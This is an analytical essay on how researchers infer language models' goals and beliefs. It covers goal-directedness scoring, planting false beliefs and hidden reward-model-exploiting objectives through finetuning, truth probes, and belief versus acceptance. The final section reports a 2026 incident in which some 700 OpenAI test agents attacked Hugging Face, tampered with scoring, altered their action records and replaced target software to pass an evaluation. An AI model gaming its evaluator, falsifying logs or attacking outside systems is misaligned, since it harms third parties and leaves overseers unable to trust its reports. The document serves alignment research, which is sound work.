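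Some researchers have compared what models say they prefer with what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found that small changes to the prompt could often reverse a choice. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) asked Claude models which topics they liked, then let them choose what to read in a virtual environment, sometimes at a cost. Stated preferences and choices were reliably correlated, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others.

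Agreement between a model's stated preferences and its choices is evidence that the stated preferences are not just noise. It is weaker evidence about which goal explains them, because a model whose goal was to seem consistent would also choose the topics it had said it liked, as long as it could remember or predict what it had said.

### Giving the model its goal

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) assign the model a goal, so they don't have to discover one, and measure how far it uses its abilities to pursue that goal. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10%. The instructions say that repeated measurements can help.

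A poor tower might show only that the model is bad at measuring. To allow for this, Everitt and colleagues ask it in a separate task to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks it judges tallest. If R is the height of the tower, the model's goal-directedness is

(average R for the model − average R for random choices) / (average R for the simulated builder − average R for random choices)

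Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder averages 16.8 and the model averages 16.2. The score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A score of 1 would mean the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if its tower was not the tallest possible.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. These models are well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the method can be applied to newer ones.

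A false belief could also lower the score, for example if a model thought that one measurement was enough. The separate height task makes this less likely, because a model that measures a block many times there evidently has some grasp of why repeated measurement helps. But the height task shows what the model *can* do only if the model tries, and trying is what Everitt and colleagues want to measure. A model that was equally careless in both tasks would make large errors in the height task. The simulated builder would inherit those errors, so the model would get a high score for goal-directedness.

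We can define ability without circularity as the best the model would do under any instructions, so the difficulty here is in measuring it. Researchers could reduce this difficulty by offering the model different incentives or training it on the height task, but they would then have to judge which incentives matter to it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests an agent's abilities first, then changes its surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also searches the agent's activations for information relevant to the goal, before and after the agent has reasoned about what to do. Such information might show that an agent failed because it misread its surroundings. It would not by itself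 show that the agent wanted to reach the goal, since an agent trying to avoid a place also needs to represent that place's location.

### Planting a belief

Researchers can train a claim into a model instead of stating it in a prompt, where the model may not believe it. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write large numbers of realistic documents that presupposed a false claim. They then trained another model on these documents, and it usually answered questions as though the claim were true, unless the claim was extremely implausible.

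Researchers can study a model's goals by training it on documents that plant a belief, then observing how it acts. Suppose they plant the belief that a certain command would let the model escape its developers' control. The model should then use the command if it wants to escape and leave it alone otherwise. The experimenters know which documents they used without assuming anything about what the model wants. Wang and colleagues propose using planted beliefs to detect models with harmful goals.

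But the experimenters can know what the model read without knowing what it believes. If they check by asking it, they have to assume that it answers sincerely. The model might only have learned to say what the documents say, the way an employee can repeat company policy without believing it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used harder tests. They checked whether models applied a planted claim to problems several logical steps away, whether they kept to it when challenged, and whether their activations represented it the same way as genuine knowledge. Models trained on documents often passed these tests, whereas stating the claim in a prompt had shallower effects. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were often brittle, and their representations in the activations could be distinguished from those of genuine knowledge.

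The tests make it less plausible that the model is merely repeating the claim, though a model that is only playing along could also apply it to distant problems. The evidence from activations is useful because it doesn't depend on the model answering honestly. The training may also have changed more than one belief. If the documents often describe AI systems using the escape command, the model may use it because it has learned that such systems do, even if it didn't want to escape before the training.

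### Planting an objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted both a belief and a goal in a model. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases, and it went on to exploit the few they had left out of this training as well.

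This is better evidence of a goal than the trained behaviour alone. A separate habit for each trained bias wouldn't explain why the model exploits the held-back ones. A goal of doing what reward models rate highly, combined with beliefs about what they rate highly, explains why it exploits both kinds. Like the moved charger in the warehouse, the held-back biases test whether one goal produces different behaviour when the relevant belief is different.

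The inference assumes that the documents gave the model beliefs about reward models. The model might instead have learned that assistants like it put chocolate in recipes, and added chocolate because it wanted to behave like a typical assistant. Researchers could test this by training it on new documents in which reward models now dislike chocolate but assistants still use it. A model that wanted high scores should then leave chocolate out, while one that wanted to be typical should keep adding it.

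Marks and colleagues also asked four teams of investigators, who did not know about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three identified the hidden objective, using the model's behaviour, training data and activations. The fourth, which lacked access to the weights and the training data, did not. Because researchers know the planted objective, they can check whether a method of investigation finds it. But the same methods may be less reliable for an objective that emerges unplanned, because the training data may contain no documents that point to it.

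Mazeika and colleagues changed preferences more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When it answered freely, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. So its forced choices changed a lot, but they predicted its free answers slightly less well than before, and they had not predicted them well to begin with. The training may have changed what the model values, but it may also have given the model a belief about which answer people expect to that kind of question.

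### Probes for truth

If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, they wouldn't need to plant beliefs in the model or ask it about them. They often try to read beliefs with a *probe*, a small program that learns to classify sentences as true or false using only the activations those sentences produce in the model. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews how this work developed.

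Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on affirmative statements in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes did not generalize to negated ones. A probe that distinguishes "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" may fail on "Paris is not in Spain", so it has not identified a general representation of truth.

Later work by Bürger and colleagues explains how this could happen. They distinguish a general truth direction in the activations from one whose effect depends on whether the sentence is negated. In simplified form, a sentence produces the activation

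m + τg + τps

Here m is an average activation, g is the general direction and s is the direction that depends on negation. The number τ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. For affirmative sentences, truth therefore moves the activation along g + s, so a probe trained only on those will tend to use that direction. For negated sentences, truth moves it along g − s. The part of the probe's score that depends on truth is then

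τ(g + s)·(g − s) = τ(|g|² − |s|²)

If g and s are equally long, the probe can't distinguish true negated sentences from false ones, and if s is longer, it classifies the true ones as false and the false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers separate g from s. According to Bürger and colleagues, g also works for new topics.

Friedman and Duede also report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear representation of truth in sufficiently large models. It carried over from one set of sentences to another, and shifting the activations along it changed whether the model treated a statement as true. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the representation affects what the model does. The finding bears on most of the conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief, though Friedman and Duede note that Goldstein and Levinstein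 find recent evidence on the model's *use* of such representations unclear.

Researchers can train a probe without knowing what the model wants. But they label the training sentences by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them, so they have to assume that the model is right about most of them. This is a modest version of Davidson's principle of charity. Training a probe therefore still depends on attributing beliefs to the model, though not desires. Assuming that the model is right is reasonable for the location of Paris, but less so for matters on which it might be badly mistaken.

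The choice of labels also affects the result. Researchers studying a model trained to play the board game Othello got very different results when they labelled squares by colour than by whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede worry that a probe for truth might likewise have found what experts commonly believe instead.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from *acceptance*. In the sense they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, accepting something means treating it as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a climber thinks an old rope would probably hold her, but plans her route as though it wouldn't. She accepts that the rope would fail, though she doesn't believe it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with the rest of her plan, just as a belief would.

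Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. If the climber had to guess whether the rope would hold a sack of sand, and had nothing to lose, she would say yes. Friedman and Duede argue that to find out which state a model is in, we need to change the evidence and the stakes and watch its behaviour across many contexts. Existing probes are too coarse for this, and it isn't clear what labelled sentences could train a better one.

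Friedman and Duede raise a similar worry about desires. Researchers often list the features of a mental state and then look for an internal representation that has them. Friedman and Duede would rather begin with what models do in varied conversations, with different tools and histories. They compare this to the study of weakly electric fish, which sense objects by producing an electric field. Earlier experiments had used signals that resembled those of other fish, so biologists discovered how the fish process signals from prey only after watching them hunt.

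The best reply from those who rely on internal evidence is that they can change the context too. Researchers could use the same probe while a model plans a cheap purchase and again while it plans an expensive one. Suppose the model treats a supplier as unreliable only when planning the expensive purchase, but the probe gives "The supplier is reliable" the same high score both times. That would suggest that the model believes the supplier is reliable and merely accepts the opposite when a mistake would be costly. Behaviour alone could not rule out that the larger sum had made the model change its mind.

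Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models, while evidence from behaviour is more limited than it is for humans. "Perfect" is too strong, because researchers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers represent. Observing more behaviour also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of behaviour fits any reward function.

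Friedman and Duede would keep internal methods and combine them with behavioural ones, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. They seem right that a probe used in one setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance. But their own test depends on changing what is at stake for the model. If the price of the purchase doesn't matter to the model, a larger sum changes nothing, and an acceptance would look as steady as a belief. The probe in the purchasing example has the same weakness. For either test, researchers need some idea of the model's goals before they can classify its beliefs.

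### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent's task was to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly interested in how the program that scored their work operated, rather than in the answers.

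An explanation of the attack has to include a false belief. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags for their tasks without using the required weakness. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting those flags.

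An observer who assumed that the agents' beliefs were true would therefore find the attack puzzling. Agents that wanted only to pass could have stopped, so she might conclude that they wanted something else from Hugging Face. If she takes their false belief into account, the goal of passing explains why they looked for information about the scorer. It also becomes less likely that they were looking for answers, since many were already confident that nobody could solve their task in the intended way.

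METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
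| Resetting the software they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two counts hardly differ, so the table alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR cautions that the two are hard to separate, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. Its staff did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

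The agents' behavior before the attack is better evidence. For about a day and a half, most of their activity on a shared message board went into replacing the software they were supposed to exploit, altering the records of their actions, and tampering with the scoring. All three would help an agent that had the flag but expected the scorer to reject it, and would be of little use to one that merely lacked an answer.

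The written reasoning supports this interpretation if it was sincere. The agents tried hard to falsify the records of their actions, so they might have falsified their reasoning too. But METR found that they didn't seem interested in doing so, and one agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. If the agents believed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, they had little motive to disguise it from the scorer. This argument is sensible, but it uses one attribution of belief and desire to support the evidence for another.

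It is also hard to tell how much the agents cared about one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but could give the others useful information, which looks like altruism. But many of these agents thought they had already seen the flag in a forbidden way and would fail anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that believes it has nothing to lose needs only a slight concern for others to volunteer. Other agents helped while noting that they would gain nothing. This is somewhat better evidence of concern, although they may have taken requests on the message board as instructions.

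A direct test would put new copies of the agents in the same position and convince them that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag. If they wanted only to pass, they should submit it and ignore the scorer. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
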